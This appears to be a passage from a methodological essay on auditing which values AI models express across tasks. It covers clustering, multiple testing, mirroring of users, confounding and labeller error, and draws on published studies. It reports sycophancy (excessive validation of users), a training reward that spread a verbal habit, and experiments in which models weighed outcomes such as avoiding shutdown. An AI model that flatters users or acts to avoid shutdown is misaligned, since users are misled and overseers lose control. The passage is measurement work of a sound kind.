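For association, the shares are the proportions of a value's appearances inside and outside the task. Relationship advice accounts for 40 percent of the appearances of healthy boundaries, where 2 percent would be expected, and other tasks account for 60 percent, where 98 percent would be expected. The divergence is 1.30 bits for healthy boundaries, 0.0007 for helpfulness and 3.43 for filial piety. Filial piety, the rarest value, ranks first, as it does with PMI.

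For dispersion, each text's observed share is its proportion of a word's occurrences, and its expected share is its proportion of the corpus. A low divergence between the two sets of shares means the word is evenly spread. Gries rescales the result so that high scores mean even spread, then subtracts the reference texts' score from the target texts' score.

Gries tested the method on the academic texts in the Brown corpus of American English. Thousands of words, including "brucellosis" and "cardiomegaly", had a perfect association score because they occurred only in academic texts. The top three words by dispersion were "results", "such" and "may". The top 50 by G² included "staining" and "bronchial", which occurred 37 and 29 times, each in only one file. Gries considered the dispersion list more useful for academic writing in general, but this was a personal judgement, with no independent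 word list to check it against.

An analyst can also combine the three properties into one score, with any choice of weights, but Gries recommends keeping them separate because combining them loses information.

Critics had already objected to Gries's earlier papers on association and dispersion. Jeaco (2023), in *How can we communicate (visually) what we (usually) mean by collocation and keyness?*, showed that another frequency strongly influences Gries's association measure and the odds ratio, and questioned whether the warnings about established measures apply to many kinds of corpus research. Like PMI, the divergence depends on the size of the task. If relationship advice made up half of the invented corpus and the rates stayed the same, the divergence for healthy boundaries would fall from 1.30 to 0.81 bits.

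Dispersion scores also work poorly for rare values. Suppose 10,000 users each have ten conversations, and filial piety appears in four conversations, each with a different user. Its divergence across users is 11.3 bits, not far from the 13.3 bits of a value that appears for only one user. Filial piety looks concentrated only because four appearances cannot cover 10,000 users. For such values, an auditor can report the number of users directly, for example "four conversations from four users".

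### Resampling users and modelling their habits

Bootstrapping measures uncertainty by drawing new samples from the existing data. To allow for clustering, the analyst draws users instead of conversations:

1. Pick users at random, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original data.
2. Include all the conversations of each user, as many times as the user was picked.
3. Recalculate the value's rate in the task and in the reference set.
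4. Repeat thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

In the example with ten conversations per user, this would widen the interval for the rate of healthy boundaries in relationship advice from about 8.7–11.3 percent to about 7.8–12.2 percent. The method needs no estimate of ρ and works when users differ greatly in how much they use the model. It is unreliable for a value that appears in only a few users' conversations, because many of the new samples will leave out most of those users.

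A permutation test asks how large a difference would be if the task labels meant nothing. Mildenberger (2023), in *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests*, calculates a word's score, shuffles whole documents between the two corpora, recalculates the score, and repeats this many times. The p-value is

(shuffles with a score at least as high as the real one + 1) ÷ (number of shuffles + 1)

Permutation testing works with any score, including effect sizes such as Log Ratio. Mildenberger randomly reassigned 1,844 transcripts of debates in the Irish parliament to two groups 100 times. The standard G² thresholds gave far more significant words than expected in most of these random groupings, but permutation testing did not.

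One user can have conversations in several tasks, which complicates shuffling the task labels. An analyst can shuffle the labels within each user's own conversations, so that every user keeps the same mixture of tasks. This tests whether the model's expression of the value depends on the task when the user is the same. Users who only ask about relationships contribute nothing, so the test needs enough users with varied requests.

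A mixed model estimates users' habits directly. For each conversation, it assumes that

log-odds of the value = baseline + effect of the task + the user's own tendency

The statistical model treats users' tendencies as draws from a bell curve and estimates how wide that curve is. A second term of the same kind can represent groups of near-identical prompts, so the model can handle both sources of clustering. But the analyst has to fit a separate model for each value. If a value appears in only a few users' conversations, it is hard to separate those users' habits from the effect of the task. The estimated effect compares tasks for a given user, so it can be larger than the difference in overall rates.

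None of these methods makes past users a random sample of future ones. *Against statistical significance testing in corpus linguistics* (Koplenig, 2019) argues that linguists should give up significance tests because their corpora don't meet the tests' sampling assumptions. Bestgen's advice is more moderate. Analysts can use residuals to choose which differences to investigate, without presenting the residuals as tests.

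### Thousands of tests at once

Even with correct standard errors, testing more values raises the chance of at least one false positive, which statisticians call the family-wise error rate. When there are no real differences, this rate is 9.75 percent for two independent tests at the 5 percent level and 14.3 percent for three.

The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of at least one false positive at or below 5 percent by setting the significance threshold for each test at 0.05 divided by the number of tests. It works whether or not the tests are independent, which matters because related values often appear in the same conversation. Huang and colleagues' cut-off of 4.33 is the Bonferroni threshold for their 3,307 values. Dividing 0.05 by 3,307 gives about 0.000015, which is the probability that a standard normal variable falls more than 4.33 from zero in either direction.

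That covers all the values in one task. The same calculation gives stricter cut-offs for someone who searches several tasks:

| What the analyst searches | Number of tests | Cut-off for the residual |
|---|---|---|
| 3,307 values in one task | 3,307 | 4.33 |
| 3,307 values in 30 very broad tasks | 99,210 | 5.0 |
| 3,307 values in 458 broader tasks | 1,514,606 | 5.5 |
| 3,307 values in 6,745 base-level tasks | 22,305,715 | 6.0 |

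A cut-off of 4.33 is therefore suitable for an auditor who decided in advance to examine relationship advice. If the auditor applied it to every base-level task, about 340 cells would pass by chance even if the normal curve were accurate and no value depended on any task.

Historical accuracy's residual of 24.55 would comfortably pass any of these cut-offs. With a within-user correlation of 0.2, it would fall below 6.0 only if users typically had about 80 sampled conversations each in that task (m ≈ 80), which is unlikely in a random sample from a single week. Published residuals of 5 or 6 would be far less secure, because a design effect of 2 would put them below 4.33.

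Bonferroni is strict because it aims to prevent even one false positive. An auditor who plans to check every result by reading conversations may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results on the list. The method that Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995 works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Multiply each p-value's rank by 0.05 and divide by the number of tests.
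3. Find the last p-value that is no larger than the result, and accept it and all those before it.

If 200 of 3,307 values passed, the largest p-value among them could be as high as 0.003, a residual of about 3.0. On average, no more than about 10 of the 200 would be false positives. Helpfulness, with a corrected residual of 3.2, fails the Bonferroni cut-off but would pass under this method if at least 89 values passed in total. Lijffijt and colleagues used this method with their bootstrap test and found 74 common words that differed in frequency between male and female authors.

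The 5 percent applies to the list as a whole, and values near the bottom are more likely to be false positives than those near the top. Before singling out one value in a public report, an auditor should check that it passes the Bonferroni cut-off or confirm it in new data.

Neither correction can repair p-values that ignore clustering, as Bestgen showed with 10,000 shuffles. Combining a correction with resampling also takes a lot of computation. The documentation for *Bootstrap Test*, software based on the method of Lijffijt and colleagues, suggests 9,999 samples, which can't produce a p-value below 0.0001. The Bonferroni threshold for 3,307 values is more than six times smaller than that. Mildenberger recommends running a few thousand permutations for every word, then millions for the promising ones.

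### What privacy rules hide

Huang and colleagues removed values and tasks found in only one or a few conversations, so the 3,307 tests leave out the rarest behaviour. Dropping a value because its total is small does not distort the tests of the others, since the total does not depend on which tasks the value appears in. Requiring a minimum number of users also removes values that come from one person, but it is only a rough safeguard. Oakes and Farrow's filter for concentrated words, which served a similar purpose, still left 170 false results per shuffle.

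A minimum number of users for each cell, meaning each combination of value and task, is more troublesome. Suppose a value is unrelated to the task and has an expected count of 10 in each of 100 tasks, with every conversation from a different user. About eight of the 100 cells will reach 15 or more by chance. If the company withholds cells with fewer than 15 users, an outsider will see only those eight, and in all of them the value will appear at least 1.5 times as often as expected. The analyst should therefore record blank cells as "below the minimum" instead of dropping them from the table.

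Tables of totals also don't show which conversations share a user, so an outsider who has only the totals can't bootstrap users, shuffle their labels or fit a mixed model. The outsider can still work out how large the design effect would have to be to overturn a result, as in the calculation for historical accuracy. If a design effect of 1.5 would be enough, the result is fragile.

Without releasing any conversations, the company could publish the number of users beside the number of conversations in each cell, or run the bootstrap itself and release the standard errors. It could also build a second table from one conversation per user. Huang and colleagues did something similar when they needed a third attribute. They drew a new sample of 1.5 million conversations, divided it by how Claude had responded to the user's values, and extracted the other attributes separately for each type of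 response.

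## Does the association come from the model or from its users?

Even when a value appears in a task more often than chance can explain, the model may only be echoing its users, who bring different concerns to relationship advice than to cover letters. Those concerns are then a confounder, meaning they are linked to both the task and the value and can produce an association between the two.

### Mirroring can produce the whole result

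Suppose users raise the subject of boundaries in half of the 2,000 relationship conversations in the invented corpus and in 1 percent of the other 98,000. Suppose also that, whatever the task, the model expresses healthy boundaries in 20 percent of conversations where users raise the subject and in 0.1 percent of those where they don't.

| Conversations (invented counts) | Number | Rate of healthy boundaries | Conversations with the value |
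|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship advice, user raises boundaries | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Relationship advice, user does not | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Other tasks, user raises boundaries | 980 | 20% | 196 |
| Other tasks, user does not | 97,020 | 0.1% | 97 |

The totals are 201 for relationship advice and 293 for other tasks, almost the same as the 200 and 300 in the original example. G², weighted log-odds and PMI would therefore give nearly the same scores, even though the task does not influence the model here. A larger corpus would only make the estimate of this misleading difference more precise.

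The explanation matters for users who never mention boundaries, such as someone who describes a controlling partner without seeing anything wrong. If the model only mirrors what users say, one in 1,000 of these users will hear about boundaries. If it raises the subject equally often with everyone who asks about relationships, one in ten will.

### How often Claude repeats its users' values

Huang and colleagues counted a value as mirrored when the labeller found it in both the user's messages and Claude's responses. Among conversations in which the user stated a value, this happened in 20.1 percent of supportive responses, 15.3 percent of those that reframed the user's concern, 9.2 percent of those that mildly resisted the user's values and 1.2 percent of those that strongly resisted them.

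The pattern results partly from how the labels were defined. The labeller was told to class a response as strong support if it reinforced the user's values, so responses that repeat those values will tend to get that label.

The rates for individual values are more informative. When users of Claude 3.7 Sonnet said they valued healthy boundaries, Claude expressed the same value 53.6 percent of the time. That is much higher than the 20 percent in the invented example, so mirroring could well explain part of the finding about relationship advice. To work out how much, an auditor would also need to know how often users seeking relationship advice mention boundaries, and how often Claude raises them when users don't.

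A mirroring rate also needs a baseline, because a model that expresses a value in most conversations will often match its users by accident. Huang and colleagues found lower mirroring rates for Claude 3 Opus and suggested that its training might favour intellectual standards over agreement. But Opus also expressed the most common values less often overall:

| Value | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when the user states it | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all conversations | Ratio | Claude 3 Opus, when the user states it | Claude 3 Opus, all conversations | Ratio |
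|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionalism | 69.3% | 21.5% | 3.2 | 52.3% | 16.3% | 3.2 |
| Transparency | 52.2% | 15.0% | 3.5 | 43.6% | 8.0% | 5.5 |
| Clarity | 51.9% | 17.0% | 3.1 | 35.9% | 9.0% | 4.0 |

Relative to its usual rate, Opus responded to these three values at least as strongly as Sonnet did.

The labels also don't record who brought up a value first. Huang and colleagues generally assume that Claude follows the user, who speaks first. But if Claude suggested setting limits and the user replied that they needed boundaries, the labeller would find the same value on both sides, just as it would if Claude had echoed the user.

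Matching labels also don't show whether mirroring is a fault. The model may be responding appropriately to what someone cares about, or it may be sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear. Even honest criticism counts as mirroring if the user asked for honesty. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy more directly, by how often Claude gave excessive validation or praise. Users sought personal guidance in about 6 percent of a million sampled conversations, and the researchers compared rates of sycophancy across topics. They used the findings in training Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview.

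### Why totals for pairs cannot settle it

To separate mirroring from the effect of the task, an analyst needs to know each conversation's task, whether the user raised boundaries, and whether the model expressed them. Huang and colleagues had totals for only two attributes at a time.

Three separate tables, one for each pair of attributes, might seem to be enough. But the two sets of counts below agree on every total that those tables would contain:

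| Conversations with healthy boundaries (invented counts) | If the model only mirrors | If it often raises boundaries unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship advice, user raises boundaries (1,000) | 200 | 103 |
| Relationship advice, user does not (1,000) | 1 | 98 |
| Other tasks, user raises boundaries (980) | 196 | 293 |
| Other tasks, user does not (97,020) | 97 | 0 |

Both columns have 201 appearances in relationship advice and 293 elsewhere, and both have 396 when users raise boundaries and 98 when they don't. Yet the model raises boundaries unprompted in 0.1 percent of relationship conversations in one column and 9.8 percent in the other. The 9.8 percent version is extreme, since it requires the model never to raise boundaries unprompted in any other task, but many versions in between fit the totals equally well. From these tables alone, an auditor could say only that the unprompted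 rate in relationship conversations is between 0 and 9.8 percent.

Researchers inside a company can avoid the limit by first dividing the conversations, as Huang and colleagues did by response type. They can then build one value-by-task table for conversations in which users raised boundaries and another for the rest. For a rare value, however, many cells in these tables might fall below the minimum size.

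Huang and colleagues also compared models within two matching tasks, which shows how much the mix of tasks can matter:

| Share of responses that strongly resisted the user's values | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| All subjective conversations | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Creative writing | 10.5% | 7.9% |
| Software development | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Opus resisted more than four times as often as Sonnet overall, but less often in both matched tasks. Its higher overall rate must therefore come from other tasks, a different mix of tasks, or both. The researchers concluded that Opus remained more "values-laden" within tasks. Its higher rate of strong support in creative writing, 58.7 percent compared with 37.2 percent for Sonnet, fits that conclusion, but the resistance figures do not.

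### How adjustment works

With all three attributes, an analyst can compare relationship advice with other tasks separately for users who raised boundaries and users who didn't. In the mirroring example, the rate is 20 percent in both relationship advice and other tasks when users raise boundaries, and 0.1 percent in both when they don't, so the association disappears.

Real results are likely to be less tidy. Suppose the 200 and 300 appearances of healthy boundaries were divided like this:

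| Task (invented counts) | User raises boundaries | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship advice | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | 20 of 1,000 (2%) |
| Other tasks | 147 of 980 (15%) | 153 of 97,020 (0.16%) |

To get a single adjusted figure, the analyst can calculate what the rate in other tasks would be if half of those users also raised boundaries:

0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 0.16% = 7.6%

The rate in relationship advice is 10 percent, so after this adjustment the value is only 1.3 times as common there, down from almost 33 times. Statisticians call this method standardisation.

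The analyst could instead reweight the relationship advice conversations so that only 1 percent of users raise boundaries, as in other tasks. The rate in relationship advice would then be about 2.2 percent, or seven times the 0.3 percent in other tasks. Both adjusted figures are correct. They differ because the task has little effect when users raise boundaries but a large effect when they don't. An auditor should therefore publish the four separate rates, which show that the model raises boundaries unprompted almost 13 times as often in relationship advice as in other tasks.

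With many attributes, there are too many combinations to compare one by one, so analysts usually fit a regression. It estimates how each attribute changes the chance that the model expresses a value while holding the others constant, much as a structural topic model does for themes. The analyst can also subtract the regression's prediction from each label and study what remains. If the regression predicts warmth in 30 percent of conversations with a certain task, topic and set of user values, a conversation where the model expresses warmth scores 0.7 and one where it doesn't scores −0.3. Averaging these scores for each model shows whether it expresses more warmth than its users' requests would predict.

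### Comparing models and languages with controls

In its July 2026 study, Anthropic controlled for task, topic and user-expressed values. The sample of 309,815 conversations included roughly 5,000 for each combination of the three models and 20 languages. Claude labelled each conversation's task and topic, the user's values, and the values in its own responses.

The researchers built the study's four scales, which they call axes, from values that tend to appear together. Responses that Claude labelled as warm, for example, were often also labelled as encouraging and less often as rigorous, so one axis runs from warmth to rigor:

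| Axis | Values at one end | Values at the other end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference and caution | Accommodation, respect for preferences | Responsible guidance, harm reduction |
| Warmth and rigor | Positive framing, encouragement | Accuracy, transparency |
| Depth and brevity | Nuance, critical thinking | Brevity, compliance |
| Candor and execution | Honesty, intellectual humility | Results orientation, optimisation |

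Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 standard deviations towards caution and 0.23 towards depth. Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.17 towards warmth and 0.14 towards both deference and brevity. Opus 4.6 was closer to the middle, at 0.10 towards rigor, 0.09 towards deference and 0.08 towards brevity.

None of these averages is more than about a quarter of a standard deviation from the centre. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are 0.38 standard deviations apart on the axis from deference to caution. If positions roughly follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The choice of model would account for only about 3 percent of the variation on that axis. But with more than 100,000 conversations per model, the standard error of each average is about 0.003 if the conversations are independent,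 so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The four axes together capture 15 percent of the variation in Claude's values that remains after the controls, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. The other 85 percent lies outside the axes, so two models could have the same four averages and still differ on many individual values. On each axis, roughly 250 to 280 of the 339 values contributed less than average. An auditor interested in the value "healthy boundaries" would need the rates for that value itself.

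Claude's responses also varied by language, leaning most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most towards rigor in English and Russian. Anthropic points out that two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might come away with different impressions of its quality.

The study does not determine the causes. Anthropic suggests that the differences between languages may arise because some have less training data, because the data contain different kinds of writing, or because Claude follows each language's conversational norms. Users also choose their own model and language, so the groups of users may differ in ways that the three controls miss. Someone who picks Opus 4.7 might write longer and more technical requests than someone who picks Sonnet 4.6, even within the same task and topic. Anthropic lists users' age, profession and region as possible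 influences to study next.

### When controls mislead

Controlling for more attributes does not always make an estimate more accurate. A task may affect the values a model expresses partly by changing the values the user expresses. For example, asking about a partner can lead someone to write about personal boundaries that they would never mention when asking for a cover letter. The user's expressed values are then a mediator, and controlling for them removes the part of the task's effect that passes through them.

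In the mirroring example, the adjusted effect of the task is zero, yet people who asked for relationship advice still encountered healthy boundaries more than 30 times as often as everyone else. An auditor who wants to describe what users encounter should therefore report the unadjusted rates. The adjusted rates show whether the model treats the same remark differently in different tasks.

Users' values may also influence which tasks they bring to the model. For example, someone already concerned about boundaries may be more likely to ask for relationship advice. In that case, users' values are a confounder, and it makes sense to adjust for them. Both accounts are plausible, and a conversation log isn't enough to determine which is right for a particular user.

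Controlling for differences between users can also hide the model's own influence. If a cautious model makes its users talk more about risk, labels based on the whole conversation will classify those users as cautious. Controlling for those labels would remove part of a real difference between models. Labelling only the user's first message avoids this, because the model has not yet replied.

Controlling for users' values works badly when the labeller misses some of them. Huang and colleagues recorded only the values that users stated explicitly, and found them in 45.1 percent of conversations. When the labeller judged how Claude responded to users' values, it also counted strongly implied ones, and found user values in 64.3 percent. By that measure, the explicit labels would miss about three in ten of the conversations that contain user values.

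To see the effect, suppose the labeller notices only half of the cases in which users raise boundaries in the mirroring example. The analyst looks at conversations where the user apparently did not raise them:

| Task (invented counts) | Conversations with no recorded mention by the user | Conversations where the model expresses the value | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship advice | 1,500 | 101 | 6.7% |
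| Other tasks | 97,510 | 195 | 0.2% |

The model treats the tasks identically, but it would appear to raise boundaries unprompted about 34 times as often in relationship advice because the labeller missed some users' remarks.

Finally, a control variable can overlap too much with the attribute under study. If nearly every conversation about romantic relationships is also a request for relationship advice, controlling for topic leaves almost nothing to compare. The result would depend on a few unusual conversations, such as requests for short stories about couples, or on the regression's assumptions.

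### Tracing a habit to its cause

A developer can go further than an outside auditor, because it can examine how it trained the model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such an investigation, though of a word rather than a value. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar with them, and OpenAI checked for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent.

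The earlier rise did not seem alarming, but mentions of "goblin" rose again with GPT-5.4. This time, OpenAI compared the personalities users could select for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin". Per response, the word was about 78 times as frequent with "Nerdy" as without it.

The association OpenAI had found, like the one between healthy boundaries and relationship advice, had several possible explanations. Users who chose "Nerdy" might have talked more about fantasy games. The personality's instructions, which called for playful language, could also have encouraged the model to use the word. Or training might have taught the model to use it.

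OpenAI looked at reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model produces many outputs and learns to favour those that a scoring rule, called a reward, rates highly. The researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the "Nerdy" personality stood out because it scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets.

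Differences between users cannot explain this result, since both groups of outputs answered the same tasks. But outputs that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness. Replacing only the creature in each output and scoring it again would show whether the reward favoured the creature or the playfulness. In either case, the model would learn to mention goblins more often. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, so readers can't judge how easily chance could have produced the 76.2 percent.

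The reward applied only when the model had the "Nerdy" instructions, so it did not explain why goblins also appeared without them. OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins during training in samples with and without the instructions, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both. The researchers concluded that the habit had probably spread from the "Nerdy" training to the model's general behaviour. They added that the habit could reinforce itself, because developers reuse some of a model's outputs as examples for later training. The examples used for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI found similar habits with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

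OpenAI retired the "Nerdy" personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.4 Thinking used the words less once the personality was gone. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the "Nerdy" personality. This supports the idea that the habit had spread beyond the personality. Training two models that differ only in whether they received the reward would be a stronger test.

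OpenAI could compare personalities to see where the habit was concentrated only after a person had suggested which word to count. Ranking contexts can also miss a habit that is growing in all of them. If mentions double both with and without "Nerdy", the personality's share stays at 66.7 percent and its ratio stays at 27. An auditor would have to compare the word's overall rate between model versions to see the increase.

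### Giving several models the same request

Auditors outside the company can control what a model is asked, even though they can't inspect its rewards. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave identical requests to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, so differences between users could not explain differences between the replies.

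The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs of values from the list in *Values in the Wild* and had language models write requests that put the two values in conflict. In one, a user wants a paragraph with no caveats promising the board that moving to the cloud will halve the company's IT costs. They also generated versions in which the user clearly favoured one of the two values. Removing failed attempts left more than 410,000 requests.

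For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers for each of two values, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The researchers scored the 12 models' replies by matching them to these scales. They measured disagreement on each request by the standard deviation of the 12 scores, using whichever value divided the models more. They selected 43,960 varied requests with a standard deviation of at least 1.5.

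On these requests, Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity. Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok more often expressed emotional depth and critical thinking, and OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency and professional excellence. For some other values, such as business effectiveness, the models differed widely but not by company.

Zhang and colleagues selected the requests because the models disagreed about them, so the results exaggerate how much the models differ in ordinary use. The requests also don't represent what people usually ask, and some of the most dangerous subjects are underrepresented because the models that wrote the requests refused to cover them. Claude 4 Opus labelled how each reply differed from the others, so adding several models similar to Claude could make Claude's values look less distinctive.

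*Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* used the same data from fixed requests to rank each model's values, then tested whether the ranking predicted which value the model would favour in requests left out of the analysis. The predictions were right 88.1 percent of the time for Grok 4 but only 62.4 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A single ranking therefore does little to predict how a model like o4-mini will respond to a particular request.

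*Where do LLM values come from* gave the 43,960 requests to versions of Olmo, an open model, from different stages of its training. Its values changed most when it learned from example replies and from pairs of better and worse replies. Unlike logs from a finished model, this comparison shows that the changes came from the model, because only the training differed between versions.

### Changing the setting

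These comparisons show how models differ, but an auditor who finds a value concentrated in one task also needs to know whether the task changes what a model expresses. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested this by giving five models the same choices between two options, either with no further context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The models could reason briefly before answering.

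For some questions, the models chose between two countries, such as which had better "vibes" or was more democratic. The researchers tested 15 countries on six such traits and repeated every question 20 times per setting. They then compared each model's choices about each trait between each pair of settings. Of these 300 comparisons, 37 percent showed a significant difference.

They also tested how much choices changed for less interesting reasons, using Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta:

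| What changed (Llama 3.3 70B) | Comparisons with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Setting | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Wording of the question | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Temperature (how much randomness the model uses) | 8 of 150 (5%) |

The figure for temperature is about what chance would produce at the usual 5 percent threshold, so the test seems to work as intended. The setting has an effect beyond the exact wording.

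The share of significant comparisons doesn't show how large the effect is. In another experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes, such as preventing a death, receiving money or avoiding being shut down. Their overall ranking of these outcomes hardly changed between settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. But 60.8 percent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of settings. The rate at which models traded money for human lives typically differed by a factor of almost 2 between the two most extreme of the five settings, and by a factor of about 1.4 between an average pair.

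The experiment shows that a task can change a model's choices even without differences between real users, but it doesn't show why. A Reddit post and a news article differ in tone, readership and point of view, and the experiment changed all three together. Trhlik and colleagues also could not tell whether the model's preferences shifted or only its guess about what the user expected. A question with no further context is itself one of the five settings, and the model's choices there were often among the most unusual. Auditors should therefore not treat answers to bare questions as the model's true values and answers in other settings as distortions.

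The study covered only English, five models and forced choices between two options. In real logs, the labeller reads open-ended advice, and a model that chooses differently in a Reddit post may not express different values when it gives such advice.

### Building the test from real requests

An auditor can combine the two kinds of evidence by starting with real requests and changing one detail at a time. The auditor could search a public corpus such as WildChat for 1,000 requests for relationship advice that don't mention boundaries, then write four versions of each, varying whether the other person is a partner or a colleague and whether the user mentions boundaries. The auditor would send every version to the model and have a labeller read the replies without knowing which version each one answers.

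Comparing versions with and without the mention would measure mirroring. Comparing requests about partners with otherwise identical requests about colleagues would show whether the model treats romantic advice differently. If the model's unprompted rates were 2 percent for partners and 0.16 percent for colleagues, 1,000 requests of each kind would give about 20 cases for partners and two for colleagues, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Smaller differences would need more requests.

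Some edited requests would sound unnatural, and the test would cover only first replies, while users may bring up boundaries later. The original logs are still needed to measure how often users raise the subject. In the example with 180 and 20 appearances, half of the 2,000 users who asked for relationship advice raised it. If the model had treated these 2,000 users as it treated users with other tasks, it would have expressed healthy boundaries in about 152 of their conversations. About 48 of the 200 appearances would therefore be due to how the model responds to requests for relationship advice.

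## Can the value labels be trusted equally in every task?

G², adjusted residuals, weighted log-odds, PMI and structural topic models fitted to value labels all treat the labels as correct. But a labeller can miss a value that a response expresses, or record one that isn't there (a false positive). The harm from these errors depends less on their number than on whether they are equally common in every task.

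### How errors weaken or create an association

The rate that an analyst sees in a task is

labelled rate = false-positive rate + true rate × (detection rate − false-positive rate)

The detection rate is the share of true cases that the labeller records. If the labeller's two rates are the same in every task, the gap between tasks shrinks by the factor in brackets, so the association usually looks weaker than it is.

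Suppose the invented corpus's counts for healthy boundaries, 200 in relationship advice and 300 elsewhere, are correct. A labeller that detects 80 percent of true cases and wrongly records the value in 1 percent of the other conversations would report 178 cases in relationship advice and 1,217 elsewhere. The value would then appear about 7 times as common in relationship advice as in other tasks, instead of almost 33 times, and its residual would fall from 60.8 to 28.9. False positives cause most of this drop, because 977 of the 1,217 cases reported elsewhere would be wrong. If the labeller missed a fifth of the true cases but added no false ones, the value would still appear at 20 times its expected count, with a residual of 54.4.

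Errors that differ by task are more dangerous. Suppose a value is truly present in 0.2 percent of conversations in every task, and the labeller detects all of them. It also records the value wrongly in 1 percent of relationship conversations and 0.1 percent of others:

| Conversations (invented counts) | Relationship advice (2,000) | All other tasks (98,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Value truly present | 4 | 196 |
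| False positives | 20 | 98 |
| Labelled as present | 24 | 294 |

The expected count in relationship advice is 6.4, which gives a residual of 7.1 and a G² of 29.6. That residual exceeds 6.0, the strictest cut-off for *Values in the Wild*, even though the tasks don't differ and the labeller would be right about this value in 99.9 percent of conversations.

Missed cases can have the same effect. If a value is equally common in advice and short stories, but a labeller detects it in 90 percent of the advice that expresses it and only 30 percent of the stories that do, the value will look three times as common in advice.

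The labels may be less accurate in some tasks than in others, partly because the labeller reads the user's request as well as the response, and the request may suggest which values to look for. Anthropic warned outside researchers in August 2026 that Claude will give an answer about every conversation if a question demands one, even with almost no evidence. In its hypothetical example, Claude concludes that a user dislikes running because they asked for book recommendations. Claude also tends to overstate problems, so it may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice", an error that would occur mainly in legal conversations.

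These warnings concern open-ended questions, especially ones that don't allow the answer "nothing notable". The labeller in Huang and colleagues' *Values in the Wild* could answer "none", but did so for only 1.4 percent of conversations. It may have labelled values that weren't there, or nearly every response in a sample chosen for subjectivity may express a value.

### What the 2025 validation tested

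Six reviewers checked the labels for 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback, because nobody could read the main sample for privacy reasons. The reviewers thought about which values they would have named, then judged whether the labels covered those values and whether the labeller's written reasoning read too much or too little into the conversation.

They accepted the labels for Claude's values in 79 of the 80 cases (98.8 percent). They accepted the labels for users' values in 93.8 percent of cases and those for response types, such as mild support or strong resistance, in 90 percent.

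The reviewers could see the labels while judging them, which makes it easier to agree with them. A conversation usually supports many reasonable descriptions, and someone who reads "helpfulness, efficiency, clarity" may accept all three even if they wouldn't have thought of any of them on their own. A stricter test would have reviewers write their own labels first. Huang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they did not measure whether different reviewers would reach the same verdict.

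The researchers did not validate the task labels, because they used the same method as the original study of Anthropic's tool. That study found that about 3 percent of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their group. According to Anthropic, its accuracy figures apply only to questions about a conversation's topic and should not be cited to support judgements about the model's behaviour. The figures are therefore some evidence for the task labels but none for the value labels.

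The 80 conversations also reveal very little about any one task. With one rejection in 80, the exact 95 percent interval for the overall rejection rate runs from almost zero to 6.8 percent. If relationship advice made up 2 percent of the reviewed conversations, as it does in the invented corpus, the reviewers would have seen one or two examples on average, with a 20 percent chance of seeing none. The chance of their meeting even one false positive of the kind in the table would be

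1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.01)^80 = 1.6 percent

Even if all 80 conversations had been relationship advice, a labeller with a 1 percent false-positive rate would have had a 45 percent chance (0.99^80) of making no false-positive errors. To rule out a 1 percent rate with 95 percent confidence, reviewers would need to check 299 conversations in that task and find no errors. They would need to check about 9,000 conversations to cover the study's 30 very broad tasks, and about 137,000 to cover the 458 narrower ones. An auditor can realistically do this only for the few tasks that matter most.

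Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a labeller detects rare values. If a value's true rate were 0.2 percent, a labeller that never recorded it would be right about it 99.8 percent of the time.

### A prayer written on request

Some disputed labels are not clearly errors. When Claude writes a prayer at a user's request, the labeller may record "religious devotion". Huang and colleagues conclude that this label fits their definition, because devotion guides what the prayer contains. But they doubt the label shows that Claude holds this value, to whatever extent Claude can be said to hold values. They add that Claude's willingness to write the prayer implies some acceptance, since it refuses content it strongly disagrees with.

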